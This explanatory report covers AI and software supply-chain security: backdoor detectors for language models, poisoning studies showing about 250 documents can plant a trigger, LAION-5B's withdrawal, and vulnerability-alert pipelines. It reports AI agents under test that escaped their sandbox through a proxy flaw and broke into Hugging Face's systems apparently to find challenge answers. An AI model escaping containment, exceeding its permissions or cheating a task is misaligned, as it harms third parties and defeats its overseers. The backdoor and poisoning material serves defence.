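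The most practical recent detector uses trigger inversion. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model fills in the rest, often with text from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then puts each string in front of ordinary questions and checks for signs of a trigger, such as answers that become unusually predictable or differ sharply from the normal ones. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior.

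Khilar's detector analyzes the suspect model's weights without running the model. It compares the suspect with the original model it was trained from and measures how strongly the changes affect each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Some fragments score high in any retrained model, so the method also needs about five clean retrained versions for comparison. A fragment that scores unusually high relative to those versions is probably part of the trigger.

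*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a third approach, which checks a model's answers while people are using it.

| Detector | Backdoors it caught | False alarms | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models | Fixed trigger phrases; models of up to 14 billion weights |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | – | The final check has to look for insecure code |
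| Khilar, ordinary attackers | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | Small models on an artificial task |
| Khilar, attackers who trained against the method | 0 of 8 models | – | The backdoors still worked perfectly |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | 92.5% accuracy | None | One backdoored model |

The tests behind the false-alarm column used too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 clean models in a row, and one that wrongly flagged two in five would have about the same chance of passing six in a row. A hub with two million models can't rely on tests this small, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would label about 20,000 harmless models as unsafe.

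Several results suggest that detection rates would also be lower outside the laboratory. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reran two earlier detectors on their own models, both did worse than originally reported. Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner may struggle when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but the later steps depend on the trigger appearing in those texts.

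Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain kinds of model, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. Khilar points out that these proofs don't cover an attacker who can only plant a backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples, which is how the backdoors in these experiments were made.

A positive result is more useful than a negative one if the detector produces a trigger. Anyone with a copy of the model can then type the phrase, compare the answers and confirm the finding, and even part of the trigger is often enough. A hub could reasonably disable a model on that evidence. The evidence might not prove an attack, though, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The model may need to come out of service either way,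 but only an attack justifies accusing its author. A clean scan gives the furniture company little reassurance, because detectors for one kind of model often fail on another, and Bullwinkel's scanner works on language models, not on models that recognize chair parts.

### What removal leaves behind

Removing a model from a hub, like quarantining a package, does not delete the copies users have already downloaded. Software that downloads a model usually keeps a local copy to reuse, and Siddiq and colleagues warn that a malicious script in that copy can run every time the model is loaded, even without a network connection.

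Other people may also have published quantized versions, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. These normally sit in separate repositories under other owners' names, so disabling the original doesn't affect them. Malicious code often doesn't survive the conversion, because a weight-only file can't hold a pickle's instructions. But the person who did the conversion had to load the original file first, which may have run the malware on their computer. If the malware stole the password to their Hugging Face account, everything the account has published since is suspect.

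A backdoor in the weights is harder to remove. Rounding the weights isn't meant to remove a backdoor and probably won't do so reliably. Further training is also unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and one kind of training meant to correct bad behavior made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion about ordinary safety training, though it notes that a specialized method did better on the models its developers tested. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

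This matters for the furniture company because its chair-part model is a fine-tuned (further-trained) copy of the one it downloaded. If the original had a backdoor, the company's version may have it too, but no advisory or label lists that version by name. Retraining the same copy on better photographs would be risky. Starting again from a different original is slower but much safer.

### Withdrawing a model from production

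Suppose the furniture company learns that Hugging Face has disabled, because of malware, the repository its image model came from. Its developers first need to find out which version they have. The model's name doesn't identify the version, because an owner can change the files behind a name at any time. Each commit has a hash, a long code that identifies one exact version of the repository. If the company's setup file specifies a hash, the developers can find the version there. If it gives only the name, each server may have downloaded whatever was newest on the day it started, so the developers have to check every server. This is fairly quick, because Hugging Face's Python library stores downloads in folders named after the commit hash.

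They should also calculate each file's fingerprint and compare it with the ones researchers publish. A match is strong evidence that the file is malicious, but a mismatch doesn't clear it. The scripts in the fake privacy filter and in the six related repositories did almost the same thing but had different fingerprints. Both contacted the same web address, so searching the company's network records for that address would have found either one.

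The response depends on whether the model could run code. If it contained a malicious pickle or script and any machine loaded it, the company has to isolate that machine and replace its passwords and access keys, as after the LiteLLM attack. HiddenLayer went further, advising anyone who ran the fake privacy filter on Windows to wipe the computer rather than try to clean it, and to end its browser sessions, since a stolen session can let an attacker in without a password. If the only danger is a backdoor in the weights, the machine is probably safe, and the company can concentrate on the outputs the model has given customers.

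In both cases the company has to stop its systems from loading the model again. This is easy to get wrong because many services automatically start extra servers when traffic rises, and each new server loads the model from the hub or a shared local store. The developers should block that commit in the company's own store and change the setup file before restarting anything.

Customers will still be uploading photographs of broken chairs, so the company needs a fallback. An earlier commit of the same model is a good choice if the attacker broke into an honest owner's account and the developers can show that the commit predates the break-in, but not if the attacker owned the repository from the start. Another model is safer, as long as it doesn't descend from the same original. The simplest fallback may be a page where customers pick the part from a list of pictures. The company should test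 the fallback beforehand and keep its own copy, because a server that fetches its model from Hugging Face at startup won't start once staff disable the repository.

The developers should save the evidence before they wipe anything. Once the hub has removed a repository, the company's copy may be one of the few left, and investigators will need it to work out what the malware did. In the privacy-filter attack, the script that installed the password stealer created a scheduled task to launch it and then deleted the task, so a machine that looks clean may have been infected. The company should copy the disk of each affected machine and save the model files with their commit hash, fingerprints, download time and network records. For a suspected backdoor, it should also save the model's inputs, including photographs, and its answers, since one of the inputs may contain the trigger. It should keep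 the saved model in a locked archive that no production system can read. Anyone who studies a pickle file should use a tool such as Python's `pickletools`, which lists the instructions without running them.

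## Can a dataset be quarantined after models have been trained on it?

A hub can take down a dataset just as it can a model, and its scanners label dataset files in the same way. Taking down a dataset stops new downloads but doesn't change models already trained on it. Training spreads the effect of each example across the weights, so nobody can simply remove that effect afterward. If the furniture company deleted its photographs, for example, its chair-part model would still give the same answers.

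Datasets are also harder to block than packages. People copy, trim and merge them and publish the result under a new name, and no installer checks with the hub before each use. A large image dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately from other people's websites. The pictures can change or vanish without anyone editing the list, so two companies that use the same list a year apart may train on different pictures.

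### LAION-5B

The best-documented withdrawal of a dataset involved LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion image addresses, each with a caption and a few automatic scores, such as how likely the picture is to be sexual. LAION, a German non-profit, built it from Common Crawl, a free index of the public web. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of LAION-5B.

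In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory research group, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) that the list led to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the work began around September, after an outsider noticed a problem in the dataset and could not get anyone to act on it.

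The researchers could not lawfully look for such images themselves, so they never opened one. They sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The outsider's sample produced no matches, but the team's own samples did. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the material, checked the matches. The team used confirmed images to find similar ones, so these checks also kept false matches from leading it to irrelevant images.

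404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations had confirmed 1,008. The search could not have found everything, because about 30% of the addresses the team checked were already dead, and some of those images may have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel's gut feeling was that the real number was two to five times what he had found.

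LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) described the removal as temporary, to last until it could make sure the datasets were safe, so it was a quarantine. LAION added that European data protection law required immediate deletion of the illegal data. It also asked everyone who had a copy of the datasets to delete it or remove the suspect links.

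LAION later complained that it learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since earlier notice would have let LAION close the downloads sooner. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that such images were in their datasets.

### Cleaning a list without publishing what was on it

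Thiel had hoped to find the bad links and delete them. But public datasets keep a history of every change, so deleting a couple of thousand links would have created a log of exactly those links, in effect a directory of abuse images.

LAION took eight months to solve this problem. It obtained fingerprints of known abuse images, along with links, from child-protection organizations, including 14 million from the Canadian center and 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain (LAION, 2024). Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had already computed a fingerprint for each image in its own list in early 2023, after researchers warned that an attacker could swap the pictures behind the links. Its staff could therefore compare the two sets of fingerprints without opening any links.

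The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British one 18 and Thiel's 1,714. LAION gives the total as 2,236, presumably because many links matched more than one list. This total is about one link in 2.6 million and includes all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed.

LAION hid those removals among millions of others. The first cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B research, also leaves out entries that scored very high for sexual content and had suspicious words in their text, about 65 million in all. The second, Re-LAION-5B research-safe, leaves out most sexual content and has 176 million fewer entries than the original. Anyone who compares the old list with a new one gets tens of millions of mostly harmless addresses. Someone with an old copy can use the same comparison to delete every removed entry, without downloading the new list or learning which links were illegal.

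LAION released both versions on 30 August 2024 and urged people with the original to switch to one of them or clean their copies this way. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading. LAION still advises against building commercial products on the data.

LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and says this refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only images that the partner organizations knew about by July 2024, and the fingerprints LAION used match only identical files, so a resized copy of a known image would be missed. Thiel's figure of two to five times more is a guess that includes a lot of ambiguous material. The true figure is unknown, and a careful publisher would repeat the comparison as the lists of known images grow.

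Copies that LAION doesn't control are harder to quarantine. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says it is difficult to clean or stop an open dataset when no central authority hosts the data. Fortune (2023) reported advice to delete derived training sets or have an intermediary clean them, but this depends on each holder hearing the advice and choosing to act.

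### The models trained on the original

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, not the list. He wanted websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. There were probably thousands of these models, and users who wanted more explicit pictures had trained many of them further. Nine days after his report came out, he knew of no site that had removed any.

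Runway, which hosted the older version of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, took it down in August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned list. According to Newsday, Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of models it was no longer maintaining. Runway removed only its own copy, eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset.

It is unclear whether the illegal images made the model dangerous. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, their presence did not necessarily change the output drastically, because the model could already combine what it had learned about sexual activity with what it had learned about children. The images probably had some influence, and repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Removing the 1,008 confirmed links before training would therefore have been right, but the model might still have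 been able to produce abuse images. For the same reason, the research-safe version is the better choice for training an image generator, since the first version keeps much more of the sexual material.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The images in LAION-5B got there by accident, whereas in data poisoning an attacker deliberately adds examples to a dataset to teach any model trained on it some hidden behavior, such as the backdoors described in the previous section.

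Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on amounts of text suited to each model's size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

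About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model had trained on far more clean text than the smallest, but this made almost no difference. Smaller experiments varied the proportion of poisoned text and its position in the training run, and the researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

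The number 250 may not carry over to subtler behavior or much bigger models, because gibberish is easy to teach and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. These were also language models, while the furniture company's model recognizes pictures. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that a large dataset dilutes the poison.

It also changes how much clean-up is enough. Removing some links to illegal images helps even if others remain, but removing only some of the poisoned documents may achieve nothing. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a search finds 700 of them. The other 300 are still more than the experiments needed, so a model trained on the cleaned data could have a backdoor as strong as before. Knowing what share of the dataset the bad documents make up therefore gives almost no indication of whether the rest is safe.

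A publisher who finds poisoned documents should trace their source, such as an account, a website or a batch of uploads, and remove everything from it, including documents that look fine. If the publisher can't trace the source, setting aside the whole dataset is safest. Removing only the confirmed documents makes sense when there is independent evidence, such as the attacker's upload records, that the list of poisoned documents is complete.

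### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who could edit a popular dataset on a hub could poison training data without waiting for someone to collect planted web pages. In July 2026, intruders got far enough into Hugging Face's systems that the company had to check whether they had edited datasets there.

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Their task was to find and exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face believes they went looking for the answers. They escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that supplied it with software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face through the machines that process uploaded datasets. According to SC Media, they ran code on 41 of these machines.

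Datasets normally run no code, but in this attack one did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes two methods. The agents uploaded a dataset file that pointed to files on the worker, so processing it returned the worker's passwords and access keys. They also put commands into a template in a dataset's configuration, and the worker ran them. Both methods attacked the hub rather than people who had downloaded the data.

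The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), and had verified that its own published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. The company closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users, including dataset owners, to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but did not ask anyone to withdraw or re-download a dataset.

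The first notice left open whether the agents had reached customers' data. The later timeline reports that they accessed the contents of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test's challenges and solutions, and that no other customer datasets were affected.

That is reassuring, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) points out that the agents did obtain write permissions, and that Hugging Face's finding of no database changes applies only to the machines it examined. A dataset owner can check separately by comparing the files on the hub with a copy saved before 11 July. A downstream user can also check if it recorded the commit hash or the files' fingerprints when it trained its model. Without those records, the furniture company would have to rely on Hugging Face's finding, because an alteration of a few hundred examples would be very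 hard to spot by eye.

### What to do with an affected model

A company that learns one of its models was trained on a bad dataset has four main choices. Unlearning, in the third row, is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples.

| Choice | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | Good reason to think the bad data had little effect | Any suspected backdoor |
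| Filter its inputs or outputs | Control over how people use the model, and knowledge of what to block | Published weights, which anyone can run without the filter |
| Fine-tune or unlearn | Examples of the behavior to remove | Unknown triggers; later users can train the behavior back in |
| Retrain | Clean data and a clean starting model | Poison that the clean-up missed |

The case for keeping a model depends on what it can do. A model that only names chair parts can't generate an abusive picture, even if its training data included a few illegal images, though the company would still have to delete any copies of those images. The evidence is weaker for image generators. Stanford judged that the illegal images probably had a limited effect, but nobody had tested this by training the same model with and without them. For poisoning, the work by Souly and colleagues is evidence against keeping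 a model just because the bad share of its training data was tiny.

Filtering can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers. If investigators have found the trigger, blocking it is quick and inexpensive, and the company can use a filter while it trains a replacement. Thiel also considered safeguards, and the Stable Diffusion models he most wanted withdrawn were the ones without them. But nobody can enforce a filter on weights that other people have already downloaded, so filtering would have done little about the copies of Stable Diffusion in circulation.

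The evidence is most discouraging for fine-tuning, which doesn't reliably remove backdoors, as the previous section explained. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to justify returning a suspect model to customers. Unlearning is harder for illegal images because a developer can't lawfully keep a collection of them to show the model what to forget. The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also shows how easily users can train a published model to produce the kind of content a developer would want it to forget.

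Only retraining fully removes the influence of the bad data, and only if all of that data is gone. LAION argues that its cleaned-up dataset is still large enough to be just as useful for research, so data is available for retraining models built on LAION-5B. But the cost of retraining a large model can be enormous. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the child-safety group Thorn recommends that developers and hosting sites remove affected models, which at least stops new downloads even if nobody has paid for a replacement.

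The furniture company is in a much better position, because it only fine-tuned its model. If the original model is sound and the photographs were the problem, the company can fine-tune the original again on clean photographs, perhaps in an afternoon. To do that, it needs to have kept an untouched copy of the original and a record of which version of the photographs went into each model it has released.

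## How do the people who use a component find out?

Registries and model hubs mostly don't know who uses a component. Anyone can install a public package from PyPI without an account, so when PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, it couldn't contact the people who had installed it that day. Security teams publish a warning instead, and each user's software has to find the warning and compare it with what is installed.

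### From a report to a developer's screen

Suppose a researcher finds a password stealer in a Python package and reports it to PyPI, which blocks the project. The researcher, or a company such as Amazon that scans new packages automatically, also sends a report to OpenSSF's shared database of malicious packages. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, copies the report into its own advisory database. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that watches the components a project uses, then checks the project's list of components against the advisory and alerts the developers if there is a match.

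GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes how GitHub copies records from OpenSSF. The import program checks that every record has the required fields in the right format, and it rejects faulty records instead of repairing them. It also has to convert the version information, because OpenSSF's records list versions one by one while GitHub uses ranges, and some records contain no usable version. GitHub sends its own npm reports to OpenSSF, so the program skips any that came from GitHub originally. In a test on live data, these made up more than half of the new npm reports each month.

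Each step can delay a warning. Amazon dated its mistaken report on FastAPI 23 May, but OpenSSF's database did not import it until 26 May, according to the log in OSV's *Malicious code in fastapi (PyPI)* (2026). The entry for LiteLLM's October release took even longer. GitHub now publishes new malware records without waiting for human review, but that saves time only after a record has reached OpenSSF. A company that wants early warning should also watch the registry itself for quarantines.

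The alert may also reach nobody. By default, GitHub emails only people who can change the project's code and have chosen to watch it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot malware alerts*. If the developer who built the furniture company's chatbot has left, the warning may sit on a web page that no one opens.

### Matching an advisory to a dependency list

A Python project usually has a short file naming the packages its developers asked for. It may also have a lock file, which records the exact version of everything the installer fetched, including packages that other packages needed. A matching tool compares the ecosystem, name and version of each entry in these files with the advisory. For the LiteLLM advisory, version 1.82.8 on PyPI matches and 1.82.6 doesn't.

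The furniture company's short file might list only CrewAI, which brings in LiteLLM. A tool that reads only that file won't find LiteLLM or raise an alert. Some tools work out the indirect packages themselves, but without a lock file they can't determine for certain which versions a server fetched on a given day. The project's files also won't list a package that a developer installed by hand on one machine, or one that came inside a ready-made container image.

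Dependabot also has gaps in its coverage. It checks only a project's main branch (the primary copy of the code) and ignores archived projects. It covers GitHub Actions, which are reusable scripts for building and testing software, only if the project refers to them by version number. A project that refers to them by commit hash gets no alerts about them, even though a hash is safer.

Matching also fails when a clean version has already replaced the malicious one. PyPI (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs take whatever version is newest. Such a build would have installed the malware if it ran while the poisoned March releases were available, and the next day's build would have installed a clean version. The dependency list would contain the same entry, `litellm`, on both days, so a tool that checks only the current list would find nothing wrong, although the attacker might already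 have the company's passwords. The company would have to search the logs of its past builds, which it can do only if it kept them.

### Why GitHub paused its malware alerts

GitHub launched malware alerts in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Advisory Database supports malware advisories* (2022), everyone who already received Dependabot alerts would get them automatically. The malware alerts did not include the update that Dependabot proposes for an ordinary flaw, because GitHub saw no remedy except to delete the package and find a replacement.

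GitHub paused Dependabot's malware alerts within weeks because of false alarms at companies that write packages for their own use and keep them in a private store. Suppose the furniture company has a private npm package called `chair-parts`. In a substitution attack, an attacker who learns the name publishes a malicious `chair-parts` on the public registry, hoping that one of the company's machines will fetch it instead. npm removes the malicious package and GitHub publishes an advisory, but the company's dependency list still contains the name `chair-parts`. Dependabot didn't check where a project got its packages, so it flagged the company's own package as malware.

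GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* points out that the alerts did show someone had targeted the company, but the public malware was already gone and there was nothing urgent to do. Customers who ran GitHub on their own servers were the worst affected. GitHub offered them a script to delete every malware advisory and alert, which would have deleted any true alerts too. The advisories stayed in the public database, and npm's own checking command kept using them.

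GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* describes the changes GitHub made when it brought the alerts back for npm in March 2026. Developers now have to turn them on, they appear separately from alerts about ordinary flaws, and a company can write rules to exclude its private package names. By default, they cover only advisories about particular malicious versions, not those about whole packages. This should prevent many false alerts caused by name collisions, since a package published for a substitution attack is usually malicious from its first version. But a look-alike package installed through a typing mistake is usually malicious from its first version too, so the default settings may produce no alert for it. A company without private packages would do better to turn on alerts for both kinds of advisory.

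False alarms remain possible when a private package has the same name and version as a malicious public one. On 28 July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced an import from OpenSSF that extended the alerts to eight ecosystems, including PyPI. Private Python packages can therefore now trigger these false alarms too.

### Publishing without review

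For an ordinary flaw, GitHub's reviewers check the package name, the affected versions and the severity before an advisory can trigger alerts. GitHub decided to skip this review for malware because a package may be stealing passwords while the report waits. It also argues that a malware report mostly answers a yes-or-no question, so reviewers have less to correct.

That second argument is weaker. Paul McCarty, a co-founder of the threat-research group OpenSourceMalware, described the evidence on some packages as a gray area, where an automated system can go from "49% malicious to 51% malicious" and publish the result as malware. In FastAPI's case the extra package was real, and it took a person to see that it didn't make the release malware.

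GitHub has three protections in case the imported data goes bad:

- **A cap on each batch.** If an import would create more advisories than a set limit, the program stops, publishes nothing and alerts GitHub's staff.
- **A link to the source.** Every imported advisory points to the exact change in OpenSSF's database that it came from, so staff can investigate whether a bad record was an honest mistake or an attack.
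- **Reversal of a whole batch.** Staff can undo everything from one import in a single step.

A cap on imported reports helps against a flood of false ones, but a single false report about a popular package would get through almost any cap. Attackers also sometimes publish hundreds of malicious packages at once, and the true reports about them could exceed the cap and stop the import just when people need it. The source link and the batch reversal only help after somebody notices a mistake, so they can shorten a false alarm but not prevent it.

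Reversing a batch of warnings also discards any true ones. For example, OSV withdrew Amazon's 157 reports in May 2026, but some of them described real malware, and Amazon had to start putting those back. McCarty thought he had found between eight and 50 such cases. Staff who reverse a batch need to recheck it record by record.

### How a retraction travels

When OpenSSF accepts that a report is wrong, it moves the record to a folder of withdrawn reports and adds the time of withdrawal. According to OpenSSF's *malicious packages*, if a report is wrong about only some versions, the record stays where it is and OpenSSF moves those versions to a separate note in it. A tool that looks only for a withdrawal date would miss this partial correction.

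According to its log, the FastAPI record was imported at 05:52 UTC on 26 May and withdrawn at 13:04 the same day. The false warning was therefore probably in the shared database for about seven hours, although its publication date suggests three days. But withdrawing the record doesn't by itself remove any copies that tools made during those hours.

Other software may never receive notice that an alert was withdrawn. Atlassian's bug report *Add an option to remove Withdrawn GitHub Dependabot alerts* reports that GitHub sent no message when this happened, so Atlassian's project-tracking tool, Jira, kept showing the alert. The suggested workaround was to disconnect Jira from GitHub, wait about half an hour and reconnect it, at the risk of losing the linked tasks. PortSwigger's *Invalid CVE saga highlights potential problems in the automated vulnerability alert process* reported that, in an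 older dispute over an ordinary flaw, GitHub could stop sending new alerts but could not retract old ones.

A scanner may also work from old data. In September 2025, attackers compromised `@ctrl/tinycolor`, an npm package for handling colors. Classmethod's *I tested extended scanning of container images containing tinycolor* found that Amazon Inspector still flagged version 4.2.0, the repaired release, as malicious, so anyone who trusted the result would have blocked the fix. The tester thought the cause was probably a database record last updated the day before.

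A person can also set up a block by hand. If a developer at the furniture company adds "never install FastAPI 0.136.3" to the company's private package store, that rule isn't linked to the advisory and will remain even if the advisory is withdrawn. The developer should record the advisory's number and a review date next to the rule, so that someone can check later whether the advisory still stands. The company's tools should also check old records for retractions.

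Keeping a block for a while after a withdrawal can be sensible. A company that automatically unblocked everything on Amazon's list in May would have readmitted some real malware. Waiting a few days does no harm if the company doesn't need the package, but for one as central as FastAPI, a developer should read the reason for the withdrawal and decide the same day whether to unblock it.

### Bills of materials and "not affected" statements

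A bill of materials lists a system's parts in a format that software can read. A vendor can give one to its customers, who can then check every new advisory against the products they have bought. As with a dependency list, customers can't use it to match an advisory to a part it leaves out.

A matching part doesn't always mean a real problem, because a product may include a flawed package without using the flawed code. Vendors can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) describes its three main fields, which identify the product, the vulnerability and whether the vulnerability is active in that product. Customers' scanners could use these statements to silence irrelevant alerts.

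*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) reports that, in practice, few tools automatically process these statements in CycloneDX, one of the two main formats for bills of materials. The study found no real bill of materials that contained such a statement, although large companies such as Cisco publish the statements separately. Of five project maintainers who answered a survey in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), three saw some benefit in the statements and two thought existing scanners were enough.

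A vendor takes a much bigger risk in saying its product is "not affected" by malware than in saying so about a flaw, because malware like that found in LiteLLM runs even if the product never calls the package. The vendor could safely say so if it never installed the bad version, or if the alert concerns a private package with the same name.

Bills of materials for models and datasets are still incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models that had more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was under 69.

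| Information in the generated list | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| License | 73% |
| Any training dataset | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

If a hub withdrew a dataset, these lists could identify the models trained on it only where the owner had named it. About six models in ten have no dataset listed. The 39% may also overstate how much of the information is useful, because the score counts any field that has been filled in, even if the entry is incomplete or false.

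Warnings about models don't reach the software that uses them either. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in more than 5,000 projects. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 projects and was the starting point for 24 other models. In the code they analyzed for recurring patterns, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or whether it was safe. These results don't show how many of the projects were in danger, because a flagged model may not be malicious and code can name a model that nobody runs. A company could look for its own exposure the same way, by searching its code for model names as well as checking its dependency lists.

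A flaw in Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which many programs use to load models, shows that the machine-readable records still need much improvement. The library could download a Python script from a model's repository before asking whether the user trusted the repository's code. If the user refused, the script didn't run but stayed on the disk. In September 2026 CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a record of the problem in a standard machine-readable format.

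A person reading the record learns that versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 have the flaw and that 5.17.0 fixes it, but the field that software reads for affected products contains only "Hugging Face Products", with no library name or version. A tool relying on that field would have to flag either everything from Hugging Face, including the repaired release, or nothing. GitHub has a separate record for the same flaw, so a tool should use that one instead.

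The flaw's severity is also disputed. The US government rated it 7.8 out of 10, while Hugging Face rated it 4.3 because the script doesn't run without the user's consent. Hugging Face's reasoning looks right for the flaw as described. A company that sorts alerts by score would treat the flaw very differently depending on which score its tool copied.

The furniture company could write a sound "not affected" statement here. From version 5.0.0, the library fetched the script only if the program used a particular option, so a company on version 5.10 that never uses the option has nothing to fix urgently. On version 4.57, loading a repository that contained such a script was enough to fetch it. Both statements are about the library, but the danger would come from a malicious model repository, and the record has no standard way to name one. For now, bills of materials and "not affected" statements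 help with the software around a model but are of little use for the model or its data.

### Too many alerts, or too slow

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda calls Dependabot "a noise machine" in *Turn Dependabot Off*. In February 2026 he fixed a flaw in one rarely used function of a small cryptography package. Through a popular database tool, 228,000 GitHub projects depended on that package. Dependabot then proposed updates to thousands of projects that the flaw didn't affect, including one that didn't use the part of the package containing the function.

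Valsorda objects that noisy alerts make people less safe. Responding to a real flaw may require replacing passwords and telling customers, but developers who get constant alerts learn to accept the update and move on. He recommends `govulncheck`, a tool for Go programs that reports a flaw only if the program can actually reach the flawed code. GitHub has also tried to reduce the noise, and since 2023 it has automatically closed some npm alerts (*Dependabot alerts now automatically dismiss false positives for npm (public beta)*, 2023).

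*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that practitioners at an industry meeting in September 2025 complained of too many alerts, scanners that contradicted each other, and automatic updates that broke their software. The best-known numbers come from a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). Developers in that study accepted only about a third of automated update requests, yet projects that received the requests updated 1.6 times as often as projects without any such tool. Developers who choose these tools may be more careful to begin with, but the result is at least evidence that people don't ignore every request.

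The argument for fast alerts is based on attacks like the one on LiteLLM. PyPI counted about 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute. If 40–50% of those took the newest version, a poisoned release would be installed 40,000 to 50,000 times an hour, in many cases automatically. Dependabot can't stop those installs, but a fast alert can prompt people whose passwords may have been stolen to replace them before an attacker uses them.

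These positions conflict less than they seem to. Valsorda's filter suits ordinary flaws, where most alerts are irrelevant and a few days' delay is usually harmless. It can't work for malware that runs on installation, and those alerts are rare enough to justify interrupting developers. GitHub is right to separate the two and to send malware alerts without review, as long as people check an alert before acting on it. The case for skipping review is weaker when a system blocks packages automatically, because a false alert then stops someone's work before anyone has looked at it. After a few more batches like Amazon's 157, developers would learn to ignore malware alerts too.

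### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this a legal duty for manufacturers of software and connected devices. Under the text adopted in 2024, the reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 and most other duties follow on 11 December 2027. Later amendments may have changed these dates.

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product if attackers are actively exploiting it. It must also report a severe security incident, which includes one that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems, so shipping a poisoned package to customers could qualify. The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

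| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the fuller notification |

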